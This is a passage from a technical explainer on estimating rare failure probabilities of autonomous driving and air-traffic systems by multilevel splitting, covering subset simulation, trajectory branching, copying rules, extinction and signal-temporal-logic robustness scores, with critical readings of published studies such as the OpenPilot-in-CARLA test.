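Suppose the algorithm proposes a change to the copy that scored 2.6 seconds, shortening one gap from 31 to 29.5 metres and slowing the lorry slightly. The new run scores 2.9 seconds, which is safer than its parent but still within 3.1, so the algorithm accepts it. It rejects the next proposal, which scores 3.6. The chain is meant to sample all the drives that come within 3.1 seconds of a collision, visiting each kind in proportion to how often it would occur naturally. It does not look for more dangerous runs within a level, as a search would.

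To see why the proportions come out right, take two lists x and x′ that both score below the level. The chain proposes the move from one to the other with the same probability in either direction. The rate of movement from x to x′ is therefore proportional to

b(x) × min(1, b(x′)/b(x)) = min(b(x), b(x′)),

and swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. As much probability flows one way as the other, so a population that starts in its natural proportions keeps them.

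The algorithm uses the score only in the sorting and the second test, and the density b comes from the tester's own model of traffic. Each run therefore has to return only one number, the score. The algorithm does not need the policy's internal signals or a derivative of the policy's behaviour, and it does not have to save the simulator's state partway through a run.

Nearly every proposed move requires a full simulation, so moving 1,000 copies by ten steps each can take 10,000 runs at a single level. With fewer steps, the copies stay too close to their parents.

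### How many runs to discard

Bréhier and colleagues prove that in the ideal case, where a new, independent run replaces each discarded one, discarding a single run per round gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation. Few people testing a vehicle would want to do this, because it takes many rounds, which must run one after another. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 runs and a failure probability of one in 10,000, calculated for the ideal case with only the discarded runs replaced.

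| Discarded per round | Rounds of simulation | Runs simulated | Relative error | Runs needed for a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4 | 3,700 | 19 per cent | 13,300 |
| 50 per cent | 14 | 7,500 | 11.5 per cent | 9,900 |
| 10 per cent | 88 | 9,700 | 9.9 per cent | 9,400 |
| One run | about 9,200 | about 10,200 | 9.6 per cent | 9,400 |

Discarding 90 per cent of the runs at each level requires about 40 per cent more runs for the same accuracy, but it needs far fewer rounds and so can finish much sooner. With 1,000 copies of the simulator working in parallel and ten seconds per run, four rounds take 40 seconds and 9,200 rounds take more than a day. Settings near the top of the table are the usual choice in practice. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives the usual range as keeping between 10 and 30 per cent of the runs at each level,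 and Gyllenhammar and colleagues keep 10 per cent.

The table doesn't show the loss of ancestors, which is probably the more serious drawback of discarding so many runs. Suppose one kind of crash develops from 1 per cent of the runs that pass a level. If 100 runs survive, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is an ancestor of that kind of crash. If 500 survive, the chance is 0.7 per cent. Once a kind of crash has lost all its ancestors, only the Markov chain moves can bring it back, and they must do so in small steps that never rise above the level.

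The right fraction to keep also depends on how many runs get an informative score. Gyllenhammar and colleagues scored runs partly by how much of the car's braking capability it would have needed to avoid a collision. Only about 6 per cent of runs from the base distribution gave a meaningful value, so sorting the rest would have been arbitrary. They therefore drew 20,000 runs in the first round and kept 5 per cent, then used 10,000 runs and kept 10 per cent in each later round. The theory of Bréhier and colleagues similarly assumes that scores vary continuously and that ties essentially never happen below the threshold.

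### OpenPilot in CARLA

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha describe their test of OpenPilot as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They started the splitting algorithm from 450 runs and repeated the computation seven times. About one in 10,000 ten-second runs came within 0.1 seconds of a collision.

Each run covered about 200 metres, which is ten seconds at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). One failure in ten thousand runs is therefore roughly one every 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). All the driving was on a short stretch of simulated road with five other vehicles close by, and the failures include near misses.

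Some of the failures occurred in bright sun and others in rain, and Norden and colleagues located them at the interface between perception and planning. Perception turns camera images into estimates of where the lanes and other vehicles are, and planning uses those estimates to decide how to drive. A test of the perception network alone might count the images it misreads. But one misread image may do no harm if the planner barely reacts to it, while a small error that persists for a second at the wrong moment could cause a crash. To tell harmless errors from dangerous ones, the tester has to run both parts together in closed loop, with the weather among the random inputs.

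The simulated system differed from the product people drive with because the simulator had no radar and no driver monitoring. On cars with a suitable radar, OpenPilot can use it to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. In a real car, OpenPilot also checks whether the driver is paying attention and relies on the driver to take over when something goes wrong, but nobody could take over in CARLA.

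Both omissions probably make OpenPilot look worse than it is on the road, though the study can't show by how much. The rate of one failure in 1,250 miles is for the camera-based software driving alone. It isn't comparable to the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in about 526,000 miles, because an attentive driver might have prevented many of the simulated failures, and the human rate excludes near misses.

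### A tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain

Splitting on its own reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with plain Monte Carlo, which is useful but far less than the ideal theory predicts. Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo for failure probabilities above about 0.001, which correspond to looser thresholds.

Both findings are roughly what the cost of the Markov chain moves would lead one to expect. Leaving aside the time spent sorting, the formula by Bréhier and colleagues gives the number of runs that ideal splitting needs for a relative error ε as

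((ln p)² − ln p)/ε².

At a failure probability of one in 10,000, ideal splitting needs 94/ε² simulations and plain Monte Carlo needs 10,000/ε², so the ideal gain is a factor of 106. At one in 1,000, it is only 18. If repeated moves, and the similarity between runs that remains after them, mean that each effectively independent run takes about 15 simulations, the gains drop to about 7 and 1.2. An overhead of that size would explain why splitting was modestly better for the rarest failures and no better for common ones.

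The tenfold figure is also uncertain. The natural way to measure the variance of a splitting estimate is to repeat the computation and see how much the results vary, but seven results give only a rough estimate of this. If the figure was calculated from those seven, and the results are normally distributed, a measured reduction by a factor of 10 is compatible with a true factor between 2 and 24.

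Norden and colleagues did report a reduction of about a hundredfold, but it came from a second stage. They trained an importance sampler on the output of splitting, which included many lists of settings that led to failure or close to it. The sampler could then draw new runs independently, with failures common among them, and weight the results back to the base distribution. This is a sensible use of splitting, because the main weakness of proposals built without such data is that they have no failures to learn from. However, the sampler can only learn about the kinds of failure that splitting found. A fair count of the runs also has to include those that splitting used to produce the training data.

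The reference value rests on only about 16 failures, so a hundredfold gain is hard to check against it. The 95 per cent interval for a count of 16 is about 9 to 26, which corresponds to between one failure in 770 miles and one in 2,200. With 10,000 runs, a method with a hundredth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 10 per cent, less than half that of the reference. Agreement between the two estimates shows that the sampler is not badly wrong but can't confirm its precision.

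Norden and colleagues also cite the proof by Bréhier and colleagues that the splitting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. But the proof covers only the ideal case, and Bréhier and colleagues note that Markov chain moves introduce bias and correlations that vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity. They add that unbiasedness should hold in a much more general setting, which they leave to a separate paper.

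An unbiased estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose a policy has two kinds of crash, with probabilities of 4 and 6 in 100,000, and the algorithm finds the second kind in only one run out of ten. For the estimate to be unbiased, the runs that find the second kind must give it an average probability of 60 in 100,000. The other nine runs in ten all give a total of about 4 in 100,000, less than half the true total of 10. There is a 48 per cent chance that seven runs all miss the second kind, and their close agreement would make the answer look reliable.

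The OpenPilot reference is enough to rule out an error that large, since a true rate of 4 in 100,000 would have produced only about six failures in 160,000 runs. But it couldn't show that an estimate had missed a kind of crash that made up a fifth of the total. For a policy that fails once in 10 million runs, such a reference would be impractical.

### Scenarios with hundreds of inputs

In practice, the number of inputs matters a great deal, mainly through its effect on the Markov chain moves. It doesn't appear in the error formulas for plain Monte Carlo and ideal splitting, so it makes no difference to their error as long as samples can be drawn from the right distribution.

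Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and each proposal changes all of them at once, each by about a fifth of its standard deviation. With 15 inputs, as in the cut-in model, about 70 per cent of proposals pass the first test, which compares base densities. With 404 inputs, the number of driving parameters in the earlier I-80 study by O'Kelly and colleagues, only about 4 per cent pass. Restoring the 70 per cent would require steps of about a twenty-sixth of a standard deviation, and the chain would then need roughly 27 times as many steps to move the same distance.

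Better moves avoid this particular problem. Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the Modified Metropolis algorithm, which applies the density test to each input separately, so that one improbable change no longer vetoes all the others. Another option for standard normal inputs z is to propose

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βξ,

where ξ is a fresh standard normal vector and β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. This move preserves the base distribution by itself, and the density test drops out entirely.

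Proposals must still pass the test on the score. If a near miss depends on a precise combination of speeds and gaps, a proposal that changes hundreds of values at once will usually spoil it, so the algorithm has to take small steps again. When the steps are too large, most proposals fail and copies stay identical to their parents. Steps that are too small all succeed but barely change the copies. The best step size also changes from level to level as the dangerous region shrinks.

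Adaptive Markov chains adjust their own proposals using the results so far. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine them with subset simulation in *Accelerated Testing and Evaluation for Black-Box Autonomous Driving Systems*. According to the review *From Research to Practice*, they first learn a distribution of scenarios from recordings of real car-following. They then simulate the black-box driving system in scenarios drawn from that distribution and give each scenario a risk score. The adaptive chains then generate the more dangerous scenarios needed at each successive level. The review says that this makes estimates faster and more accurate, but gives no figures.

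When a chain changes its rules in response to its own history, the simple balance argument given above no longer applies. Cérou and Guyader mention a result for a related family of algorithms: the extra variance from adapting the proposals can cancel out when there are many samples. This is encouraging for large populations, but less so when a slow simulator limits the study to a few hundred runs.

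The review is useful mainly because it includes feedback from people who test driving systems for a living. Its researchers, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, presented 17 papers to 21 practitioners from a single automotive company. Commenting on the work by Ji and colleagues, the practitioners named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation of subset simulation. More generally, they said that even simple cases need many parameters, and that it was unclear which parameters the published studies included and how the studies dealt with the growing number of combinations.

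This appears to conflict with Corso and colleagues' claim, in their survey, that multilevel splitting scales better to large numbers of inputs than the cross-entropy method. Both can be true. The cross-entropy method has to fit an explicit distribution over all the inputs at once, which splitting avoids, but the cross-entropy method does so poorly with hundreds of inputs that splitting can beat it and still do poorly itself. Better Markov chains also don't help with the base distribution, which still has to be estimated from data. The number of pairs of inputs that might be correlated rises from 105 with 15 inputs to 79,800 with 400, more than six times the number of cut-ins that Gyllenhammar and colleagues had recordings of.

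Extra inputs can also make a set of failures look more varied than it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes 330 scenarios from a search tool called DoppelTest, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove. The same could easily happen in the last population of a splitting computation, where hundreds of failing runs may descend from a few ancestors and differ mostly in inputs that don't matter. This doesn't necessarily bias the estimate, but there may be far fewer distinct problems to fix than failing runs.

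*From Research to Practice* classifies the work by Ji and colleagues as critical scenario generation, along with 15 other papers, most of which search for failures without estimating how often they happen. The practitioners were mainly concerned with whether generated scenarios were realistic and would fit into the company's existing tools, rather than with failure rates. Their comments on one of the search methods also apply to splitting. Splitting over settings needs scenarios that a program can alter slightly and simulate again thousands of times, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its engineers can't yet search or modify freely.

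## Branching a simulation partway through a run

Splitting over scenario settings copes poorly with noise that enters during a run, because each noisy reading becomes another setting. A sensor that takes 20 readings a second adds 200 settings in ten seconds. *Trajectory splitting* avoids these extra settings by copying a run partway through and letting each copy continue with fresh randomness.

Air-traffic researchers usually call the method an *interacting particle system*. A particle is one simulated run and its complete current state. The only interaction is that copies of the particles that reach a level replace those that don't.

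### From one level to the next

With N particles and levels fixed in advance, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Start N particles from the base distribution, and simulate each until it reaches the first level or the run ends.
2. Record the share of particles that reached the level.
3. Save the complete state of each of these particles at the moment it arrived, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the saved states until there are N particles again.
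5. Continue every copy with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or the run ends, and go back to step 2. Stop after the last level, which is failure itself.

If Sₖ of the N particles arrive at level k, the estimate is the product of the shares:

p̂ = (S₁/N) × (S₂/N) × … × (S_K/N).

The algorithm has to follow the score during the run, so for the lane change it uses the time-to-collision at each instant. A run reaches the 1.5-second level the first time this value falls to 1.5. (Testers can also let the algorithm choose the levels from the observed scores, as in splitting over settings.)

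Branching a simulation partway through a run uses no Markov chain moves, so it avoids the bias that comes with them. *Random Assignment Versus Fixed Assignment in Multilevel Importance Splitting* (Ma and Blom, 2022) cites a proof by Cérou and colleagues that the estimate is unbiased even with a limited number of particles, though it can still be far too low most of the time.

### Restarting from a near miss

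Suppose that 6.2 seconds into a simulated lane change, the car is halfway across the line, the lorry ahead has just touched its brakes, and the time-to-collision has dropped to 1.5 seconds. This is the third of the six levels in the invented example. The probability of failure from here is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so about one continuation in 1,000 ends in failure, compared with one run in a million from the start. The lorry driver brakes harder in some continuations and the driver behind eases off in others, so the tester sees many possible endings to a situation that took thousands of ordinary runs to produce.

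Each continuation also takes less computation, because only the last 3.8 seconds need simulating. The saving is modest. If particles reach the first level about halfway through a run, six rounds take at most as much computation as three and a half rounds of complete runs.

Compared with splitting over settings, branching partway through a run saves computation mainly because it never has to reject a run. A copied particle has already reached its level, so it needs no test. It also doesn't need a long chain of small moves to make it differ from its parent, provided the rest of the run contains enough randomness.

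The drawback is that copies share the same history up to the point where they branch. If the simulator draws the rain and the angle of the sun at the start, every descendant of a particle has the same rain and sun angle. After six levels, all 1,000 particles may descend from a handful of starting conditions, and the algorithm cannot recover the others. Trajectory splitting therefore suits failures that develop through events during the run. When failure depends mainly on the starting conditions, splitting over settings works better because it keeps varying them.

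### What a snapshot must contain

To continue a run from the middle, the tester needs a snapshot of everything that affects what happens next. The positions and speeds of the vehicles are easy to record, but the snapshot must also include the other drivers' intentions, any commands that have not yet reached the brakes, and the memory of the driving policy. A policy may keep the last few camera images, the internal state of a recurrent neural network, or the output of a *filter*, which combines successive noisy measurements into a running estimate of where other vehicles are.

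The state must have the *Markov property*, meaning that once the present state is known, the past does not change the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose the policy has tracked a motorcycle for three seconds and the snapshot leaves out the tracking filter. Each copy then restarts with no record of the motorcycle, and the car may pull out in front of it when the original would not have. The algorithm would estimate the failure probability of a car that loses its tracking history whenever it gets into danger.

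The policy can remain a black box, because a snapshot can copy the computer's memory without interpreting it. But the tester needs much more control than in the OpenPilot study, where the simulator only had to return a score for each run. Saving a single program is fairly easy. It is harder to freeze a driving system made of several programs that exchange messages, and impossible to copy one that includes a physical brake unit on a test bench.

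If the simulation is exactly reproducible, a tester can branch a run without snapshots by recording its random numbers. To branch at 6.2 seconds, the simulator replays the run from the start with the same numbers and switches to new ones at 6.2 seconds. This loses the saving in simulated time but keeps the other advantages.

### Copies that cannot diverge

Fresh randomness must enter the simulation after a particle is copied. If everything after the start is deterministic, all the copies do exactly the same thing. The neural network itself can be deterministic, as long as its sensors are noisy or the other drivers behave unpredictably.

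When particles differ only in their starting positions, splitting does not improve the estimate, because each copy repeats its original's path. Suppose that of 1,000 such particles, 100 reach the first level, ten of those would reach the second, and one would fail. The algorithm copies each of the 100 ten times, and 100 of the 1,000 copies reach the second level. It copies each of those ten times, and 100 of the 1,000 new copies fail. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Plain Monte Carlo would have given the same answer from the first 1,000 runs, since exactly one of them fails.

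This problem can occur even when a simulator appears to have a lot of randomness. *Interacting Particle System based estimation of reach probability* (Ma and Blom, 2023) demonstrates it with a car driving through dense fog towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The driver first sees the wall from 120 metres away and starts to brake after a random delay. Stopping takes 50 metres, so the car hits the wall if the delay exceeds 3.5 seconds. When the most common delay is 0.8 seconds, the exact probability of a collision is 7.0 in 100,000.

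They compared two ways to simulate the delay, with 1,000 particles and 100 repetitions of each. In the first, the simulator in effect fixes the delay when the wall comes into view, and every copy inherits it. The levels correspond to a driver who still hasn't braked after 1.75, 2.5 and 3.05 seconds. On average, about 93, 8 and 1.4 distinct particles were left at these levels, and the rest were duplicates. Only four of the 100 repetitions gave a nonzero estimate, the same number as for plain Monte Carlo. This is to be expected, because a collision could occur only if one of the original 1,000 delays exceeded 3.5 seconds, which has a probability of about 7 per cent.

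In the second version, each copy draws the rest of its delay afresh, given that the driver has not yet reacted. For the delay distribution in this example, the chance that a driver who has not braked by time s will still not have braked by time t is

exp( −(t² − s²)/(2μ²) ), with μ = 0.8 seconds.

Of the drivers not yet braking after 1.75 seconds, about 8 per cent are still not braking after 2.5 seconds, and the fresh draws reproduce this share. Between 82 and 99 distinct particles survived at each of the later levels. All 100 computations gave a positive estimate, with an average of 6.97 in 100,000. The typical error of a single computation was 21 per cent, almost exactly what the formula for the ideal case predicts. With shorter delays and a collision probability of 4.1 in 100 million, the error was only 28 per cent.

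Ma and Blom also added random jitter to the car's position, which made nearly all the copies distinct. This improved the version with inherited delays, but half of its computations still returned zero, and its typical error was 244 per cent, compared with 19 per cent with fresh delays. Counting distinct copies is therefore a poor check. The copies need fresh randomness in whatever determines whether the car crashes, which here was the driver's reaction, and the jitter hardly affected that.

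The same mistake is easy to make with an ordinary driving simulator. A complete snapshot includes the state of the random-number generator, so a tester who restores it without changing the seed gets identical futures. If the simulator chose a sensor's failure time at the start, that time needs the same treatment as the driver's delay. But a persistent trait, such as an aggressive driving style, belongs to the state, and the copies should keep it.

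### How many copies each survivor gets

When 300 of 1,000 particles reach a level, the algorithm has to turn 300 states back into 1,000. One way is to draw 1,000 times at random from the 300, but by chance this leaves about 11 states with no copies, while others get seven or eight. *Fixed assignment* copies the states as evenly as possible. Each gets three copies, and 100 of them, chosen at random, get a fourth.

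Uneven copying does harm when some survivors are in more danger than others. Let gᵢ be the chance that a copy of survivor i reaches the next level. Given the S survivors, Ma and Blom's results for the variance of the next share all have the form

(1/(N S)) × ( Σ gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) + c × [ Σ gᵢ² − (Σ gᵢ)²/S ] ).

The first sum is the unavoidable uncertainty about whether each copy gets through. The term in square brackets measures how much the survivors' chances of getting through differ. Only the factor c depends on the copying rule, and the table gives c for 300 survivors and 1,000 particles.

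| Copying rule | Factor c |
|---|---|
| Draw all 1,000 at random | 1 |
| Keep each survivor once, draw the other 700 at random | 0.70 |
| Copy each survivor three times, draw the other 100 at random with repetition | 0.10 |
| Fixed assignment | 0.07 |

With 250 survivors, fixed assignment would give each exactly four copies, and c would be zero. In the 2022 paper, Ma and Blom prove that fixed assignment never has a higher variance than the other three rules, over any number of levels, for quantities that vary continuously at random. Their 2023 paper extends the proof to *general stochastic hybrid systems*, which combine continuous quantities, such as position and speed, with modes that can switch suddenly, such as "not yet braking" and "braking". Most models of vehicles with drivers or failing equipment are hybrid systems of this kind.

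The rule adds no computation, so there is little reason not to use it, but the benefit at a single level is usually small. If half the survivors have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the next level and the other half have none, fixed assignment lowers the variance of the share that reaches it by about 10 per cent compared with fully random assignment.

Ma and Blom tested three of the rules on a randomly growing quantity for which the exact answer is known. The quantity starts at 1 and has a one in 10 billion probability of reaching 1,717 within a fixed time. They placed ten levels so that one path in ten gets from each to the next, and ran 1,000 computations with 1,000 particles each. At the fourth level, which a path has a one in 10,000 probability of reaching, the relative error was 44 per cent with fixed assignment and 46 per cent with the other two rules. At the tenth level, it was 301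 per cent with fixed assignment and 554 per cent with fully random drawing.

The comparison at the tenth level is rough, because a few very large estimates dominate the measured errors. With a coarser time step, the error for random drawing was 912 per cent. Even the smallest of these errors is about ten times the 30 per cent of the ideal case. Timing probably explains most of the gap. The levels depend only on how high the quantity has climbed, and most paths that reach the first level do so too late to have time to reach the tenth. The few that reach it early account for nearly all the chance of success, but they get no more copies than the rest.

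A level based on distance alone has the same weakness on a road. Two cars three metres apart get the same level whether they are closing slowly or fast.

### Extinction

If no particle reaches the next level, there is nothing to copy, and the algorithm stops with an estimate of zero. This is called *extinction*. It happened in about a quarter of Ma and Blom's computations for the tenth level, even with fixed assignment.

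An estimate of zero means that the particles ran out before any reached failure, not that the system is safe. The levels they did pass can still give a rough upper limit on the failure probability. A run must pass every level to fail, so if the particles died out after level six, the product of the first six shares estimates the probability of passing level six, which is larger than the failure probability. In the OpenPilot type of algorithm, the scores determine each level, so some runs always pass and the particles don't run out.

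When the tester repeats the computation, the average must include the zeros from computations that end in extinction, because the nonzero estimates are too high on average. If a quarter of the computations end in extinction and the tester discards them, or restarts each one until it succeeds, the result is on average a third too high. Including the zeros makes the average correct in theory, but Ma and Blom's average with fixed assignment was 28 per cent too low after 1,000 repetitions. Some of that error came from the simulation's time steps, which miss brief crossings of a level, and the rest may have arisen because a few rare, very large estimates did not occur.

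### Two aircraft on opposite courses

Air traffic was an early test of the method because collisions are extremely rare and the models contain plenty of randomness. From 2006 onwards, Henk Blom, Jaroslav Krystul and Bert Bakker applied it to a European proposal for *free flight*, in which aircraft keep themselves apart. Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018) recall in *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability* that the early model had 28 continuous variables as well as discrete states, and needed very many particles to keep enough distinct ones. They also found that whether splitting worked could depend on the technique used to simulate sudden changes, a problem that Ma and Blom later explained with the example of the car in the fog.

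The method did well in dangerous scenarios, where collisions developed out of gradual random motion, but failed in a safer one. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) simulated two aircraft at the same altitude, about 250 kilometres apart, flying straight at each other at 240 metres per second each. If neither manoeuvred, they would meet in just under nine minutes.

The simulation used eight levels. The first three depend on predicted positions. A particle reaches the first level if the aircraft are on course to come too close within eight minutes, and the next two levels shorten this to 2.5 and 1.5 minutes. From the fourth level on, the aircraft must actually be close together, and the distance threshold shrinks to about 100 metres horizontally and 40 metres vertically at the last level, which counts as a collision. Predictions suit the early levels because two aircraft 100 kilometres apart are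 in no immediate danger, so their current distance is a poor guide to which runs to copy.

Basic splitting still typically returned zero from the fourth level onwards. Nearly all the risk came from rare failures of the communication system that all the aircraft share. While communications work, the aircraft almost always avoid each other. If communications haven't failed in any particle, the algorithm has nothing useful to copy. Placing the distance levels closer together doesn't help, because copies of a near miss with working communications are unlikely to produce a collision without them.

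Blom and colleagues solved this by combining splitting with importance sampling. They divided the particles into four groups by whether shared communications were working and whether the first aircraft's decision-making process was working. They made particles switch groups more often than they would in reality, and weighted them to compensate. At each level they restored every group to 5,000 particles, so the rare conditions were always represented.

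Ten computations gave an average collision probability of 1.9 in 10 million, with a standard deviation of about 4 per cent of that average. The shares passing each level varied more than their product, which is the final estimate. In the first four computations, the share passing the fifth level ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, while the final estimate ranged from 1.76 to 1.96 in 10 million. A high share at one level tended to go with a low share at another, so the spread at a single level can overstate the uncertainty in the final estimate.

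Communication failures accounted for more than 98 per cent of the collision probability. When the researchers made the relevant equipment 100 times as reliable, the collision probability fell about a hundredfold. Designers can act on such a result, but the method needed a list of the system's modes and the probability of each switch between them, so it could not treat the aircraft as black boxes. A neural network has no labelled mode for "about to misread the scene", so a tester could not reserve 5,000 particles for that mode.

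### Drones and air taxis south of Paris

Few applications to drones have been published. In the most detailed, *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* (2021), Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues built a simulator for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation. The simulator covers an area of 24 by 16 kilometres south of Paris, with air taxis, surveillance drones and drones passing through. Each aircraft has a remote pilot and carries DAIDALUS, NASA's reference system for detecting and avoiding other traffic. DAIDALUS follows written rules. It projects the aircraft forward at constant velocity and advises a change of direction or altitude, which the pilot must carry out.

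Here one particle is the state of the whole region. When any two aircraft come within a set distance, the algorithm saves every aircraft's position, speed, position estimate and flight plan, along with the weather and the condition of every system. Copies started from this saved state diverge because of factors such as navigation errors, transmission delays and the pilots' reaction times.

Stroeve and colleagues simulated air taxis flying between the towns of Orsay and Brétigny-sur-Orge, using 5,000 particles that each covered 12 hours of traffic, or about 360,000 flights in total. They defined four levels by horizontal and vertical distance: 100 and 30 metres, 50 and 15 metres, 25 and 10 metres, and 11.3 and 2.5 metres. The last level was a collision, with distances based on the size of the air taxi. The probability of reaching a level fell from one in 100 flights for the first to one in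 10,000 for the last.

A collision rate of one in 10,000 is not very low for a simulation of this size. At that rate, plain Monte Carlo over the same 360,000 flights would have produced roughly 18 to 36 collisions, depending on whether the rate counts a collision once or once for each aircraft, with a relative error of about 17 to 24 per cent. The experiment shows that the simulator can save and copy a complicated state, but not that splitting can reach probabilities that plain Monte Carlo can't.

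DAIDALUS reduced the probability of a close encounter, within 50 metres horizontally and 15 vertically, from 6.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 flights. All the remaining encounters happened over the two towns, partly because the researchers had switched DAIDALUS off during vertical take-off and landing, which NASA did not design it to handle. In a separate scenario with drones crossing the area, the advice helped most when pilots responded after about three seconds instead of nine and followed both the direction and the altitude guidance. Pilots who followed only one of the two did better when they followed the altitude guidance.

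Stroeve and colleagues also accounted for failures that affect the whole region, such as the loss of satellite navigation. They simulated each combination of working and failed systems separately, multiplied each result by the probability of that combination, and added up the products. This is simpler than the weighted switching in the air-traffic study, but the number of combinations doubles with every additional system.

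### Two cars and one gap

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, applied this line of work to cars. Two automated cars drive at 20 metres per second in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and both decide to move into the same gap in the middle lane. One of them can become aware of the other. After a random reaction delay, it calculates the time-to-collision and returns to its own lane if the result is 10 seconds or less. Without this awareness, the cars always collide under the researchers' settings.

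Six nested ellipses around each car define the levels, and a particle reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses of that size touch. The smallest ellipse is the tightest that encloses the car, and contact between the two smallest counts as a collision. Because an ellipse around a rectangular car extends beyond its sides, some near misses also count as collisions. The simulation adds noise and sudden jumps to each car's position and randomizes the reaction delay. Each copy draws a new delay, as in the improved fog simulation.

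Zaker and colleagues varied the size of another ellipse, the area of awareness. The first column of the table below gives this size as the distance between the centres of the two cars, when side by side, at which awareness begins. Each splitting figure is the mean of 100 computations with 100 particles each.

| Awareness begins at | Splitting, collisions per million runs | Plain Monte Carlo, collisions per million runs |
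|---|---|---|
| 3.60 metres | 191 | 180 |
| 3.71 metres | 86 | 79 |
| 3.81 metres | 7.6 | 0 |
| 3.87 metres | 2.9 | 0 |
| 3.96 metres | 0.54 | 0 |

The estimate falls from 1.9 in 10,000 to 5.4 in 10 million, a factor of about 350, with an extra 35 centimetres of warning. A result this sensitive reflects the scenario as much as the benefits of awareness. The cars are 1.61 metres wide, so even in the last row they detect nothing until the gap between them has shrunk to about 2.3 metres.

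The results table gives means but no spreads or count of extinctions. The layout of the levels gives some idea of how large the errors must be. In the last row, awareness begins only after the two outermost ellipses have touched. Because the cars always collide without awareness, every particle reaches that point, and the probability of 0.54 in a million depends entirely on the other four levels. If those levels have equal passing probabilities, about one particle in 37 passes each. Even in the ideal case, a single computation with 100 particles would have a relative error of about 155 per cent, and the mean of 100 computations would have an error of about 16 per cent. The true error could be considerably larger.

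Zaker and colleagues regard the zeros for plain Monte Carlo as evidence that splitting is superior, but the zero in the third row is puzzling. The figures of 180 and 79 look like counts from a million runs. They can't come from 10,000 runs, which would give only multiples of 100 per million. If the third row also had a million plain runs and the splitting estimate is right, those runs should have produced seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 2,000. Either that row used far fewer runs, or the splitting estimate is several times too high. The 100 separate estimates behind each mean would help settle the question.

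Each car steers by a short hand-written formula that turns the wheels in proportion to the car's distance from the target lane and corrects for sideways speed. The car's state consists of five numbers that describe its motion and one variable that records whether it is driving straight, changing lanes or turning back. This state is very easy to save and copy, whereas a driving policy with a camera, a tracking filter and a recurrent neural network would have far more state to save.

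## Using written traffic rules to decide where runs branch

Zaker and colleagues used ellipses around two cars to decide when to copy a run, which makes sense when the failure is a collision. But a car can also break a traffic rule without coming near anyone, for example by braking for no reason, and distance is then a poor guide to how close it came to breaking the rule. A tester can write each rule in a formal language and have a computer calculate the score from it, rather than invent a new score for every rule.

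### From a rule to a number

*Signal temporal logic* is a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements, called *predicates*, compare a quantity with a limit at one moment. An example is "the gap ahead is more than 20 metres". Words like "not", "and" and "implies" combine predicates, and words like "always" and "eventually" specify when the combination must be true.

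Every rule in this language has a *robustness* value, the margin by which a run obeys it. The value is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. Robustness can therefore serve as the score, with a failure threshold of zero. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, calls this numerical reading a key advantage of the language.

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, build the value up from the predicates. Write sₜ for the state of the simulation at step t, and ρ(A, t) for the robustness of statement A at that step. Then:

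- For a predicate, ρ(g(s) > 0, t) = g(sₜ).
- For "and", ρ(A and B, t) = min( ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t) ).
- For "always", ρ(always A) is the smallest value of ρ(A, t) over all the steps that the rule covers.

Suppose a car changing lanes must always keep more than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead and more than 10 metres from the vehicle behind. The table shows an invented run of five steps, with all values in metres.

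| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ahead | 32 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
| Gap behind | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Margin ahead (gap − 20) | 12 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Margin behind (gap − 10) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| "And" (the smaller margin) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "Always", up to this step | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The robustness of the whole run is 1 metre. The car obeyed the rule, but at step 3 the vehicle behind was only 1 metre outside the limit.

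Real rules are more complicated. A usable safe-distance rule applies only to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the required gap grows with speed, and a driver whom somebody has just cut in front of needs a few seconds to restore the gap. In words, the rule becomes:

always ( a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not cut in during the last few seconds, implies the gap is safe ).

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a paper on an open-source monitoring tool, gives the robustness of "A implies B" as max( −ρ(A), ρ(B) ). A car can satisfy a safe-gap rule of this form either because the gap is safe or because the rule doesn't currently apply.

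This creates two problems for splitting. When the grace period after a cut-in ends, the exemption disappears in a single step, and the value can drop from well above zero to well below it without passing through the levels in between. The value also mixes units, since a rule may compare a margin in metres with one in metres per second. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would multiply the speed margin by 3.6 and leave the distance margin unchanged. The signs would stay the same, so the same runs would break the rule, but the algorithm could keep different runs.

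### The robustness of an unfinished run

Trajectory splitting depends on when a run first fell below a level, so it needs the robustness of the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole run. The last row of the table gives these partial values.

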